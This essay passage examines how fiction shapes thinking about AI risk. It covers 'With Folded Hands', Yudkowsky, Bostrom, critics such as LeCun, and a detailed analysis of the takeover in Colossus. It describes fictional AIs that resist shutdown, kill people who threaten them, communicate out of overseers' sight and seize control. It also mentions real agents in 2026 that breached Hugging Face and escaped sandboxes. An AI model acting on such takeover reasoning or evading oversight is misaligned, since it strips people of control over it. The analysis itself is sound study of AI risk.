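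By this standard, "With Folded Hands" teaches that too much protection is bad for people, which most people already know. It is less obvious that robots with no faults and a kindly instruction would produce this result, and many people who accept the moral would not have predicted it. So the reasoning in a story can be informative even when its moral is trivial. Green (2022), in *Fiction and Epistemic Value*, draws a related distinction between defenders of fiction who think it gives people knowledge and those who think it gives them understanding. Someone might know every fact about a family quarrel but understand it only after seeing how the facts fit together. Iris Vidmar, answering Stolnitz in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2019), argued that modern theories of knowledge have more room for what literature offers than Stolnitz allowed.

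Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen object to searching fiction for truths. According to *Truth, Fiction, and Literature* (1996), a review of their book of the same name, they hold that neither fiction nor literature has any essential connection with truth. On their account, a text is fiction because its author intends readers to make believe what it describes, and intends them to do so partly because they recognise that intention. When critics discuss a novel's theme, they mostly ask how well the author developed it, and rarely whether it is correct. This may well be right about literary criticism, but readers can still learn truths from fiction even if it has no essential connection with truth. A researcher can take an argument from Williamson's story without judging the story's literary merit.

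The philosopher Gregory Currie raises the most damaging doubt, because it concerns evidence. In *Book Symposium*, a summary of his book *Imagining and Knowing*, he says that people often exaggerate how much they can learn from fiction. According to the literary scholar Brian Boyd in *Learning from Fiction?*, Currie thinks the supposed lessons of fiction are less reliable than those of science or philosophy because they don't go through peer review, experiment and argument. Readers also can't rely on their feeling that they have learned something. De Smedt and De Cruz mention an experiment in which people read a story containing invented facts and later claimed to have known those facts before reading it.

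*Imagining and Knowing*, a review of Currie's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that even before he gets to the empirical evidence, his account of what fiction is biases him against the idea that we learn from it. That may be a fault in the book, but evidence that readers do learn from fiction is still missing. Boyd replies to Currie that scientists depend on imagination too, and that their boldest discoveries often overturn what had seemed secure. He is right about where ideas come from, but scientists then test theirs, and Currie's complaint is that readers of novels don't.

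Vidmar (2013), in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction*, says that claims drawn from literature are at best hypotheses until something further confirms them. She cites David Novitz, who thinks readers have to test the hypothesis in the world, and Davies, who adds that different claims need different kinds of support. If so, whether a story teaches depends on the kind of claim a reader takes from it, and it makes little sense to ask whether stories teach in general.

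### What a story could establish

A story might establish that something is possible. Suppose someone claims that a robot that could never commit a crime, and cared only for human happiness, would be bound to be good for people. A single coherent counterexample, even an invented one, would refute that claim. But a skilled writer can make an impossible scenario seem coherent, and plenty of readers have enjoyed time-travel novels whose plots contradict themselves.

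A story can also help to establish that a conclusion follows from certain premises. De Smedt and De Cruz give the example of *The Languages of Pao*, a 1958 novel by Jack Vance in which a ruler's adviser invents separate languages to turn parts of a peaceful population into warriors, engineers and merchants. The plan relies on the theory that language determines thought, which is probably false in this strong form. A reader can still learn something about what would follow if it were true, such as the political danger of having castes that no longer think alike. But novelists seldom list their assumptions, so a reader has to write them out and check that the plot depends on no others.

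Third, a story might show that a concept is useful. One example is perverse instantiation, the over-literal obedience that Yglesias suspected in Skynet. In Bostrom's standard example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. The concept is useful because it also picks out cases that nobody invented to illustrate it, such as the call-centre staff who satisfy the letter of their pay scheme by hanging up on customers. A good concept should also leave some failures out, and this one excludes a dishwasher that floods the kitchen because it is broken.

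No story by itself can establish that an event is likely, because its author chose the ending. Let A be a story's assumptions and C its catastrophe. Then

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A).

At best, the story shows that its conclusion C is certain given its assumptions A, so P(C | A) = 1. The probability of C must then be at least P(A), but the story gives no evidence of whether P(A) is one in two or one in a million. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls treating the plot as if it settled the matter "generalization from fictional evidence". A reader should raise her estimate of C only if she already had good reason to believe the assumptions and had never noticed that they led to C, in which case her evidence for C is what she knew before reading the story.

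### "With Folded Hands" as an argument

Underhill, the hero, sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds a new shop selling humanoids, sleek machines from a distant planet called Wing IV. Their motto, which they call the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The next morning one of them asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its services. He says he would rather run his own business and look after himself, and it replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive. On the way home he drives through a red light, and a humanoid helping the police explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

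Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids and to have been running from them for almost fifty years. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, he then builds a device to stop them, but it fails. The humanoids operate on his brain and afterwards explain that he had a tumour. Underhill, terrified of the same treatment, assures them that he is perfectly happy.

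Without the characters, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The humanoids do whatever best satisfies the Prime Directive.
2. When obeying people conflicts with guarding them from harm, guarding comes first.
3. Any avoidable risk of injury or unhappiness counts as harm, even if the person accepts it.
4. Almost everything people choose to do carries some such risk.
5. Stopping people does them no harm that the humanoids count, or none that they can't afterwards remove.
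6. The humanoids can stop people, and people can't stop or change the humanoids.

Therefore, the humanoids will stop people from doing almost everything they choose to do.

The conclusion follows without any premise about hatred, ambition or faulty machinery. So the story does defeat the claim that a well-meaning and law-abiding robot is bound to be good for people. It is also an impure case of perverse instantiation, because the humanoids carry out "guard men from harm" to the letter but don't carry out "obey" at all when Underhill tells them to leave him alone. His wishes conflict with his safety, and the directive, as the humanoids recite it, has no rule for such conflicts. They settle every one in a way that he, and eventually their own inventor, would reject.

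### Changing the premises

Williamson needs the humanoids to follow their directive perfectly to make his point. If they were only pretending to follow it, as Underhill suspects when he sees the contract and calls it blackmail, the story would be about a swindle, and readers would learn only to beware of salesmen. Engineers would have to determine whether anyone could build a machine that follows a sentence so faithfully.

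If obedience came first instead, Underhill and everyone else could send the humanoids away. But anyone could also order one to rob a bank, so there was a reason to put safety first. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the story as an answer to Isaac Asimov, who had set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the same magazine in 1942. Asimov's robots also had to obey orders unless doing so would bring a human being to harm. Williamson took much the same ranking and asked what would happen if the robots followed it strictly. In Dennett's terms, he was turning a knob on Asimov's thought experiment.

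The premise about what counts as harm can vary by degrees. Let b be how much an activity matters to someone, h the harm it can be expected to do, and w the weight that the humanoids give to harm. They allow the activity if b > w × h. Early in the story, Underhill happily mends a screen door. Say that this is worth 10 to him and that the expected harm from a bruised thumb is 0.1. A robot with w = 1 weighs harm just as he does, but any robot with w below 100 would let him carry on. Williamson's humanoids act as if w were infinite, so they forbid anything with any risk. With w = 3, Two Rivers would have strict speed limits, but people could still ride motorcycles. The total ban therefore depends on an extreme setting that Williamson chose. Still, any robot with w above 1 will forbid some things that the person, weighing the same risks, would sensibly do.

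That almost everything carries some risk is simply true, and the one premise that readers can check for themselves without knowing anything about robots.

If the loss of freedom counts as harm, the humanoids injure Underhill every time they stop him, and they have to weigh one injury against another. Williamson removes this conflict with brain surgery, since a man who no longer minds losing his freedom has apparently lost nothing. In the sequel, when the hero's wife complains of boredom, the humanoids give her a drug that wipes out her memories. These are the purest cases of perverse instantiation in the two works. Both assume that being happy means feeling content. If a machine measures happiness that way and can alter brains, altering them may be the easiest way to succeed.

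Williamson relies most on invention for the humanoids' power. When Sledge describes his science to Underhill, Underhill privately counts the impossibilities. One is a signal that travels infinitely fast, which the humanoids need because a single brain on Wing IV, 109 light-years away, controls them all. At the speed of light, a humanoid would wait 218 years for the brain to answer a question. Williamson could have put a brain in every town instead, so little depends on the signal. It matters much more that nobody can switch the humanoids off. If Sledge's device had worked, Two Rivers would have had an unpleasant few weeks and then recovered. Williamson decided that it would fail, and his own sequel, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, "puts a more hopeful complexion on matters".

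Some details affect how readers feel without being part of any premise. The humanoids have blind steel eyes and purring voices, and they know Underhill's name before he gives it. If they had the manner of a cheerful nurse, the argument would be the same but much of the dread would be gone. The choice of Underhill as hero also matters, because he sells a rival product and is about to go bankrupt. The woman shown toiling at a huge industrial machine in the humanoids' sales booklet might well have been delighted with them at first. The argument shows only what the humanoids would do. To call that a disaster, a reader needs a further premise about how much freedom is worth compared with safety, and Williamson picked the character most likely to supply it.

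## The view that fiction misled more than it prepared

To get an argument from "With Folded Hands", a reader has to strip out the characters and test what is left. Hardly anyone does this after watching a film. Critics think that films affect people's judgment anyway, mostly for the worse, but they disagree about what people should believe instead. Yudkowsky and Bostrom think that AI could end humanity and that films make people reason badly about the danger. The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan, the artist Dejan Grba and the computer scientist Yann LeCun think that an AI takeover is itself only a film plot, and LeCun would like people to stop worrying about it.

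### Memories of things that never happened

Yudkowsky coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. He set out the argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). More than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films were true, so he had to explain what was wrong with mentioning them.

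Yudkowsky begins with how events get into a story. An author chooses them because they make a good story, not by sampling them from the world. Even an author who tried hard to forecast would be limited by the form, because a novelist has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can spread her confidence over many. Yudkowsky parodies a novel that tries to do the same, in which the hero boards an alien ship with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%.

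Yudkowsky argues that people need evidence to decide which ideas are worth considering. Suppose the police know only that one of a city's million inhabitants committed a murder. Each bit of evidence halves the number of suspects, so it takes about 20 bits to identify the murderer, and the first 18 leave about four suspects. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to find out whom to suspect. A detective who starts by asking whether the dentist on Mill Road did it doesn't have that evidence, however fairly he then questions the dentist. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they ask whether AIs will put humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*. He calls this a 100-bit claim, and they don't have the 98 bits that would make it worth asking about.

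Starting from a film also narrows the discussion. People who begin with *The Matrix* picture robot armies winning after a long struggle, then discuss who would win and who should. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* He compared this to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Such discussions never reach the questions of how many kinds of mind engineers might build, or how much depends on how they build the first one.

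Yudkowsky suggests that people treat the Terminator films as history from another planet. They evidently don't take them as prophecy, since nobody who saw them hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. But when someone talks about building a very clever AI, people object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing a real event. Yudkowsky once caught himself reasoning this way. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was using a fictional character's experience to argue about the real world.

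The worst effect, in his view, is that people use borrowed images instead of forming their own. He quotes Robert Pirsig on a student who could think of nothing to write about the town of Bozeman because she was trying to remember something worth repeating instead of looking for herself.

These arguments defeat anyone who cites Skynet as something that happened, but they are a weaker case for keeping films out of the conversation. The detective had a duty to search the whole city, but most people who mention *The Terminator* weren't about to survey the possible futures of AI, and without the film they might have considered none. An unreliable source can also be worth following up if it includes a motive that someone can check, and skluug found one in Skynet's reaction to the people trying to unplug it. Yudkowsky notes that a glimpse of one word can shift people's estimates and asks what a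 two-hour film might do. That is a reasonable worry, but he doesn't report anyone measuring the effect. Even so, someone who brings up a film should offer a few other ways that things could go before debating that one.

### Dull disasters

Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that if television, films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, they should suspect themselves of overrating the futures that make good stories. He calls this good-story bias. His example is a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and no other civilisation replaces it. He thinks this may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Few such films exist, so people may find the idea far-fetched.

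Correcting for the bias means giving less probability to exciting scenarios and more to dull ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filmgoer gives a 10% chance to a robot war that humans win and 1% to a sudden extinction by AI. After the correction, she might give them 5% and 3%. Her total falls from 11% to 8%, but she now thinks extinction is three times as likely. Sceptics who cite the bias to show that the public exaggerates AI risk have missed this possibility. Bostrom thought the correction might raise the estimate of the total risk of human extinction and similar disasters.

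A sceptic can still apply Bostrom's rule to Bostrom himself. An AI that outwits its makers and seizes the world is the plot of *Colossus*, and it makes a very good story. It would be much harder to film a decline in which offices hand over one tedious task after another to software until nobody can take the work back. By that rule, people who worry about AI should probably give this kind of decline more credence than they do.

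Bostrom couldn't say how strong the bias is, or whether it exists. He called the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous, and cited one study suggesting that the public estimates everyday risks fairly rationally. Some stories also end in catastrophe, including two in his reference list, *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*. But Shute's characters have months to wait for the fallout, and Kubrick's have time for frantic telephone calls, which gives both stories their material. An author would have very little to write about if extinction came without warning.

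### Turing and the laundry mangle

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the fear of a machine takeover, which is Bostrom's subject, to Alan Turing and Good, who had worked together at Bletchley Park, and to what they read. In 1951 Turing predicted that machines would take control in the way Samuel Butler mentions in his 1872 satire *Erewhon*. The people in the novel fear that machines will evolve and overthrow them, so they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, after a long argument about whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen liked. Butler wrote in a later preface that he meant to show how a false analogy can sound convincing. Heffernan concludes that Turing took the satire literally and that the AI industry has done so ever since.

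She borrows the critic Frank Kermode's distinction between fictions and myths, which are fictions that people no longer recognise as fictions. The takeover myth is convenient, she argues, because an industry that worries about rogue machines needn't think about the environmental and social damage it is already doing. She calls this displacement, an unconscious defence in which people replace a responsibility they can't acknowledge with a fear they can admit.

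Even if Heffernan's history is right, it doesn't make the fear false. A woman who dreams that she left the oven on has no evidence that it's on, but it may be, and she can check. Turing also gave reasons for expecting machines to overtake people. In the passage Heffernan quotes, he says they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These may be poor reasons, but an engineer can assess them without reading *Erewhon*. The diagnosis of displacement is weaker still, because it assumes the belief is false and only explains why people would hold it. A believer could reply that Heffernan writes about the climate because a machine takeover is too frightening to face, and nobody would learn anything about machines from that either.

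Heffernan's history of *2001* weakens the defenders' case more. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky while making the film, and came away convinced that a machine cleverer than people would develop emotions like theirs. The resulting character, HAL, became what Heffernan calls a "holy grail" for AI researchers, who were still asking half a century later whether anyone could build his equal. Because Good advised Kubrick, the similarity between HAL and Good's ideas is not independent support for them, though a viewer who finds HAL convincing may think that an artist and a scientist reached the same view separately.

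Heffernan does not object to learning from stories. She pays attention to the factory owners in *R.U.R.*, who grow rich while workers lose their jobs and governments use the robots as soldiers. This is a better use of the play than reading it as a schedule of future events. It also partly supports the defenders' case, because if a play can teach people about profit, it can presumably teach them about machines, though they would have to check either lesson against the world.

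Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is more worried about what science fiction does to researchers. He grants that it can supply metaphors and material for thought experiments, and reports that some colleges use it to teach computer science. But he thinks it also makes certain ideas so attractive that scientists adopt them whether or not they are sound. He points out that nobody has a precise definition of intelligence, and that the arrival of a superintelligence would be a unique event, so forecasters have no earlier cases to check their predictions against. He also suspects that warnings about advanced AI are good for business. Leading AI companies argue that others may not build it safely, and that only prominent firms like themselves should therefore be licensed to try.

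This kind of ignorance doesn't support the sceptic's case, though, just as a doctor who can't identify a lump hasn't shown that it is harmless. Grba also objects that a program with a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument only requires control to be a means to that goal, as money is for people with very different goals. Grba also spends a long stretch of the paper on the people who worry about these risks, including their wealth, their politics and a convicted fraudster among them. This may be a reason to distrust their judgment, but it isn't evidence about whether machines are dangerous.

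Grba's criticism of false precision is more convincing. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He called this his subjective opinion, but a percentage still looks like a measurement, and people who repeat it tend to leave out the word "subjective".

### Why a machine would want power

LeCun disputes the plot in which the machine turns on its makers. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published in Scientific American in 2019, argues that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. People confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate, they write, because the two evolved together in violent primates. They cite Asian elephants, whose females are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance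 in order to mate. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argue that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a machine becomes ambitious simply by becoming clever, as HAL and Skynet may well have taught some viewers to think. But it doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on instincts. Zador and LeCun also cite Asimov's First Law, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm, as if it showed how easily people could set a safe goal. In Williamson's 1947 story, robots with nearly the same goal end up performing brain surgery on people. Zador and LeCun's article is a good example of what Yudkowsky complained about, because they started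 with the films, refuted the motive they found there and concluded that an accidental takeover was hardly worth worrying about.

LeCun, who has since left Meta to build a rival kind of AI at his own company, AMI Labs, has not changed his mind. The title of an October 2026 interview with him, Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), sums up his position. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blames the year's rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test AI systems. A columnist in Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* adds that LeCun thinks the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did exactly what people had asked of them. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as telling a panel in Seoul on 12 October that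 AI taking over the world is just science fiction. He also said that present systems aren't clever enough to control humanity, that progress will be too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly, and that with proper standards developing AI is safer than building jets.

These arguments about ability and engineering are harder to dismiss than the one about elephants. But jets became safe because engineers assumed that they might crash, and a leaky sandbox suggests that AI companies haven't reached that standard. The agents were doing as people asked, but that isn't reassuring, since perverse instantiation also begins with an obedient machine. LeCun may still be right about the cause. Perfil's columnist describes it as a fault in the plumbing, and someone waiting for Skynet to become conscious could easily overlook that kind of fault. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed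 OpenAI's management rather than the agents, but unlike LeCun, who concluded that there was nothing to fear, he concluded that companies must answer for such failures.

LeCun thinks the fear itself does harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. He gives no figures, and he is talking about what they read, not about films. But defenders of science fiction who see a frightened public as a benefit should also take the harm to these students into account.

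### Warnings that work as advertisements

In 2021 the game designer Alex Blechman joked about a novelist who invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company that proudly announces it has built one. The novelist Charles Stross considers this a worryingly accurate summary of Silicon Valley. One of his examples in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...* (2023) is Mark Zuckerberg, who had by then spent $10 billion on the metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*.

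Noah Smith replied that Stross's billionaires mostly copied hopeful fiction. That fits Mars colonies and long lives better than it fits Zuckerberg's metaverse. The novelist Tom Gammarino, in World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023), recalls that the metaverse in *Snow Crash* comes with economic inequality and a virus that can infect users' brains. He also mentions that Neal Stephenson, the novel's author, was hard at work on a metaverse himself, so if Zuckerberg ignored the warning, Stephenson did too.

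In much of his essay, Stross makes a different complaint, that the magazine editors Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell filled the genre with right-wing politics and a faith in technical fixes, which today's billionaires absorbed as boys. Smith points out in *In defense of science fiction* that, if so, the billionaires understood those stories perfectly well. He suspects that the books did little to shape their views, because a boy who found Robert Heinlein on the shelf could also have found Ursula Le Guin, and people tend to choose books that suit them. He admits that this is only a hunch.

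Gammarino argues that fiction can mislead even people who read it correctly. He cites the film director François Truffaut, who said that every film about war ends up being in favour of it, because the film makes war exciting. According to Gammarino, stories about dangerous AI have the same problem, because their promise of a spectacular future is much stronger than their warning that machines will destroy people. In *Ex Machina*, a rich recluse builds a beautiful thinking machine, and a young engineer might leave the cinema wanting to be the recluse, but with better security. I. J. Good had read about a machine that refused to design its successor, and he still wanted people to build one quickly.

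The only truly anti-AI story Gammarino can think of is *Dune*, in which humans destroyed their thinking machines ten thousand years before the plot begins, so readers have none to admire. *Dune* also helped bring Harms to the subject of AI risk, so a warning can evidently hold people's attention without making a display of the thing it warns against. Companies don't always find portrayals of AI flattering, either. Heffernan reports that IBM withdrew its support for *2001* when it heard what HAL was going to do.

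People who build machines say that fiction inspired them, and they mostly name optimistic stories. "We want to make Star Trek real," Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, told Pentagon leaders in January 2026, according to Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026). He may have been using the series to promote a plan he already had. The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, whom Kubrick invited to advise on *A.I.*, works on emotional robots inspired by *Star Wars*. HAL is the best example of a warning that became a goal, though the researchers who wanted to match him presumably wanted to reproduce his ability to converse, not his killing of astronauts.

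Tyler Austin Harper, the other critic Smith was answering, goes further than Stross. He argues that science fiction has little political effect but does inspire inventions, most of them bad. One of Smith's readers objected that the genre can't be useless for good and all-powerful for harm. But its influence could be nearly that lopsided, because preventing a technology takes more cooperation than building it. A billionaire who loves a novel can hire engineers to build what it describes. Someone frightened by the same novel has to persuade governments and rival companies to hold back, and a single refusal may be enough to defeat the effort.

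## How plausible the takeover in Colossus is

LeCun dismisses an AI takeover as science fiction, so it is worth checking whether the plot of a good science fiction story would work. *Colossus* suits this better than *The Terminator* because the machine states its purpose, it does not act out of a hatred that would need explaining, and a viewer can follow each step from its first message to its rule over the world.

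### The novel and the film

D. F. Jones was a British author who may have served as a Royal Navy commander throughout the Second World War, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F*. *Colossus* was his first novel and, in the encyclopedia's view, the best of the three he wrote about the machine. Kirkus Reviews (1967) called its impact "stunning". Joseph Sargent's film adaptation opened in New York on 4 May 1970, according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*. Critics mostly liked it, though Tom Milne of Time Out, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes' *Colossus*, complained that the script "develops cold feet" after an excellent beginning. Few people saw the film at first, so whatever it could teach reached a small audience. It cost $2 million to make, and by October 1970 it had taken about $309,000 in the cinemas that the trade paper Variety tracked.

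The film follows the novel closely. In both, the computer scientist Charles Forbin designs Colossus to run his country's nuclear missiles, and the president proudly tells the world that a machine is now in charge of the country's defence. Jones's novel is set in the 1990s, in a United States of North America, and its Forbin has misgivings that the president brushes aside. The essay *Colossus*, on a University of Southern California site, calls such doubts "strangely absent" from the film. Jones's version is easier to believe, since people who work on dangerous projects often worry about them and get overruled. In the novel, Colossus punishes sabotage by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles, while in the film it blows up one missile site in each country. The film closes on Forbin's defiant "Never!" when the machine predicts that he will come to love it. He gives the same reply in the novel,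 but the last word there is "Never?"

### What people do before the machine acts

The story is vague about the mandate Colossus receives. In a passage Kirkus Reviews quotes, the novel's president gives the machine responsibility for "the defense of the nation" and of the free world. By the end of the film, Colossus is telling a television audience that people built it to prevent war. These two goals would lead to different behavior. A machine that only had to defend America would have failed if it held American cities hostage. The takeover makes sense only if the goal is to prevent war everywhere, and neither Jones's novel nor Sargent's film shows anyone choosing that goal.

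People also build Colossus so that nobody can interfere with it. It sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor, behind a belt of radiation. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a detailed review of the film's technology, finds nearly everything the machine does believable. Its one major exception is that the engineers left themselves no way to unplug it. The USC essay *Colossus* rates the film very differently but has the same objection. It doubts that both superpowers would give up control for good, and concludes that the film's warning is "disarmingly ineffectual".

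Giving Colossus control of the missiles, with no way for people to shut it down, is more sensible than it looks. Pynadath (2007), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a humorous series that makes some serious points, compares Colossus with HAL, which came from a space programme and which an astronaut could shut down. Colossus came from a military programme whose designers feared Soviet interference more than they feared the machine. An enemy gains nothing by blackmailing a president who has no power over the missiles, just as robbers gain nothing by threatening a shop manager who can't open a time-locked safe.

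Unlike Colossus, though, the safe opens in the morning. Forbin could have kept the Soviets out and still let, say, five officials acting together shut the machine down. The film isn't consistent about the seal either, since his programmers can still feed test programs into Colossus. The military's fear of its enemies explains why it would keep strangers out, but only the plot requires it to keep everyone out permanently. Pynadath also asks why the air force ever agreed to pay for a machine that would put it out of work.

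### From the first message to the missiles

Once it is running, Colossus reports that there is another system, Guardian, a Soviet counterpart that American intelligence had failed to identify. This is plausible, because Colossus monitors more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices, and part of its work is looking for enemy weapons. It is convenient that the Soviets have finished a similar machine at almost the same moment, but rivals do tend to build the same weapons.

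Colossus then asks for a link to Guardian. In the novel the request alarms Forbin because, according to the blurb in Hachette Australia's *Colossus*, his computer shouldn't be able to ask for anything. The request suits the machine's goal, because it can't prevent a war without knowing what the other side's missiles will do. It is less plausible that the governments agree. The American president hopes to find out what Guardian can do, but he is connecting the computer that runs his missiles to an enemy's, and he begins to worry about secrets only after the two computers are exchanging them.

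The machines begin with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour, and then move to a language that no human can follow. This could happen without malice, because nothing limits two computers to a speed and notation that people can read unless someone sets that limit. Forbin's team could have made a readable record a condition of the link, but apparently didn't think of it.

It is less obvious why the machines cooperate. They belong to rival countries, and Pynadath notes that they have different designs, one centralised and the other not. If each only had to protect its own side, they might still agree not to attack, as human governments have done, but neither would have a good reason to merge. If both had the goal of preventing all war, neither would lose anything by merging. So the alliance depends on two secret teams on opposite sides of the Cold War giving their machines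 nearly the same goal. This is possible, because both governments wanted to deter an attack, but it is a large coincidence and nobody in the story remarks on it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also cooperated, but they all came from one company.

Accounts of the film disagree about how far Colossus and Guardian cooperate. The USC essay says Colossus destroys Guardian after they merge their data, which would be more of a conquest. But The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the two as a single entity at the end, and according to RetroZap's *Colossus*, the machine announces that they are now one.

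When the two governments cut the link, both machines demand it back. The leaders refuse, so Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. A nuclear strike usually starts a war because the other side's leaders strike back, but here the leaders on both sides have handed control of their missiles to the machines. Once the machines are working together, they can destroy a town without any risk of escalation, so the strikes are less absurd than they seem for machines that exist to prevent war.

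The details are weaker. With the link down, the machines couldn't have arranged the exchange, so they must have agreed on it earlier or each guessed what the other would do. In the film, Colossus stops the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys an oil complex and a nearby town. The Soviets had been trying to restore the link and ran out of time. Sci-fi Interfaces calls the deadline unreasonable. It was also bad strategy, because threats work when people expect to be safe if they comply, and Colossus has just killed people whose government was complying. The strike follows from the machine's position, but the film destroys the town to show the audience that the machine is serious.

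### Keeping control

Colossus next turns to the people who could stop it. When it discovers that Forbin is secretly meeting his Soviet counterpart, it has Soviet agents kill the counterpart because it no longer needs him, and it puts Forbin under constant watch. Both actions serve its goal, since Forbin knows the machine better than anyone and is both the person most useful to it and the greatest threat.

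The next part mostly serves the story. Forbin asks Colossus for privacy in bed and tells it that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress, so that she can carry messages to him there. Colossus points out that he may *want* a woman every night but doesn't *require* one, yet it accepts the arrangement. A machine that listens to the whole world's communications would have a strong reason to listen there too, and it could have refused the request. But without these private meetings, Forbin would have no way to plot against Colossus, and the film would end much sooner.

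The sabotage is well thought out. Colossus can launch missiles, but according to Sci-fi Interfaces it can't aim them. It also has no hands, so people must service the warheads. The two governments plan to use this routine maintenance to replace the triggers with fakes over three years. When Colossus orders crews to point the missiles at countries it doesn't yet control, the saboteurs see a chance to replace the triggers faster. Some of Forbin's programmers also try to overload the machine with a test program, but it detects the attempt and has them shot.

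Colossus also notices the fake triggers, but lets the work continue until its broadcast to the world, when it sets off two of the missiles. Its discovery is plausible because it has cameras in the silos by then. Waiting also helps it show everyone that even a careful plan will fail. Still, the timing makes more dramatic than strategic sense, because Colossus lets people disable its only weapon for a while, which is a strange risk for a machine to take.

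In the broadcast, Colossus offers people a choice between death and peace with plenty. It promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, and orders people to build a much larger computer, on Crete in the film and the Isle of Wight in the novel. Some of this goes beyond preventing war, but hungry countries may fight, and well-fed people have less reason to rebel.

In *Colossus*, a short essay in the magazine Strange Horizons, Scott gives the reasoning behind the offer. Humanity is the main cause of war, so a machine that must secure peace has to control humanity. This is a nearly pure case of perverse instantiation. If one power holds every missile and no country can raise an army against it, there is no war. Colossus can destroy towns and shoot programmers without breaking its instruction, because a ruler who punishes his subjects isn't fighting a war. Forbin's employers wanted peace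 so that people could go on living as they liked, but the purpose they gave the machine mentioned only war.

Sci-fi Interfaces defends the machine on different grounds, with a sum. Wars have killed between 150 million and 1 billion people in all of history, so a ruler who kills a million to prevent another billion deaths gets an excellent return. Let *d* be the amount by which machine rule lowers the chance of a war that would kill a billion. On a count of deaths alone, the rule is worth having if

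*d* × 1,000,000,000 > 1,000,000,

which means that *d* only has to exceed 0.001, or one chance in a thousand. The essay itself points out that people in fact got through the Cold War without a dictator. That is a good reason to be glad, but surviving once doesn't show that the risk was below one in a thousand. The better objection is that the sum leaves out everything except deaths. In any case, Colossus doesn't need it. A machine whose only aim is to prevent war would take over even if its rule killed more people than the war would have.

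Instrumental convergence appears throughout the second half of the story. Sci-fi Interfaces uses the term and lists the machine's efforts to reason better, improve its own hardware, control people by killing them and get weapons. Murder isn't on Bostrom's list, but Colossus kills to preserve itself, and self-preservation is on the list. The link, the cameras and the computer on Crete would be just as useful to a machine that wanted to maximise wheat production. Unlike Skynet, Colossus also states its goal.

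SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* (2015) doubts that the world powers would ever accept rule by a machine. But Colossus could rule without their consent if nobody could organise a refusal. A technician who is willing to die may still go to work if the machine has a missile pointed at his children. Keeping control this way for decades would be much harder, because Colossus depends on people to run its power supply, maintain its warheads and build its successor, and thousands of them would have reasons to do the work badly. The film makes the seizure of power fairly convincing, but ends before Colossus has to govern.

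### What the story leaves out

In the opening scenes of *Colossus*, people give the machine control of the missiles, which lets it take over. Jones doesn't explain how it might have gained that control by persuading people, hacking systems or paying for access. For anyone worried about real systems, how a machine would get that far is a large part of the problem.

Pynadath jokes that Colossus could have done as well with a single rule, "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." That rule wouldn't have found Guardian or the fake triggers, but he is right that Colossus's power comes mostly from its missiles. A fairly stupid computer with the same powers, sealed off in the same way, would also have been a catastrophe, though it might have ended sooner.

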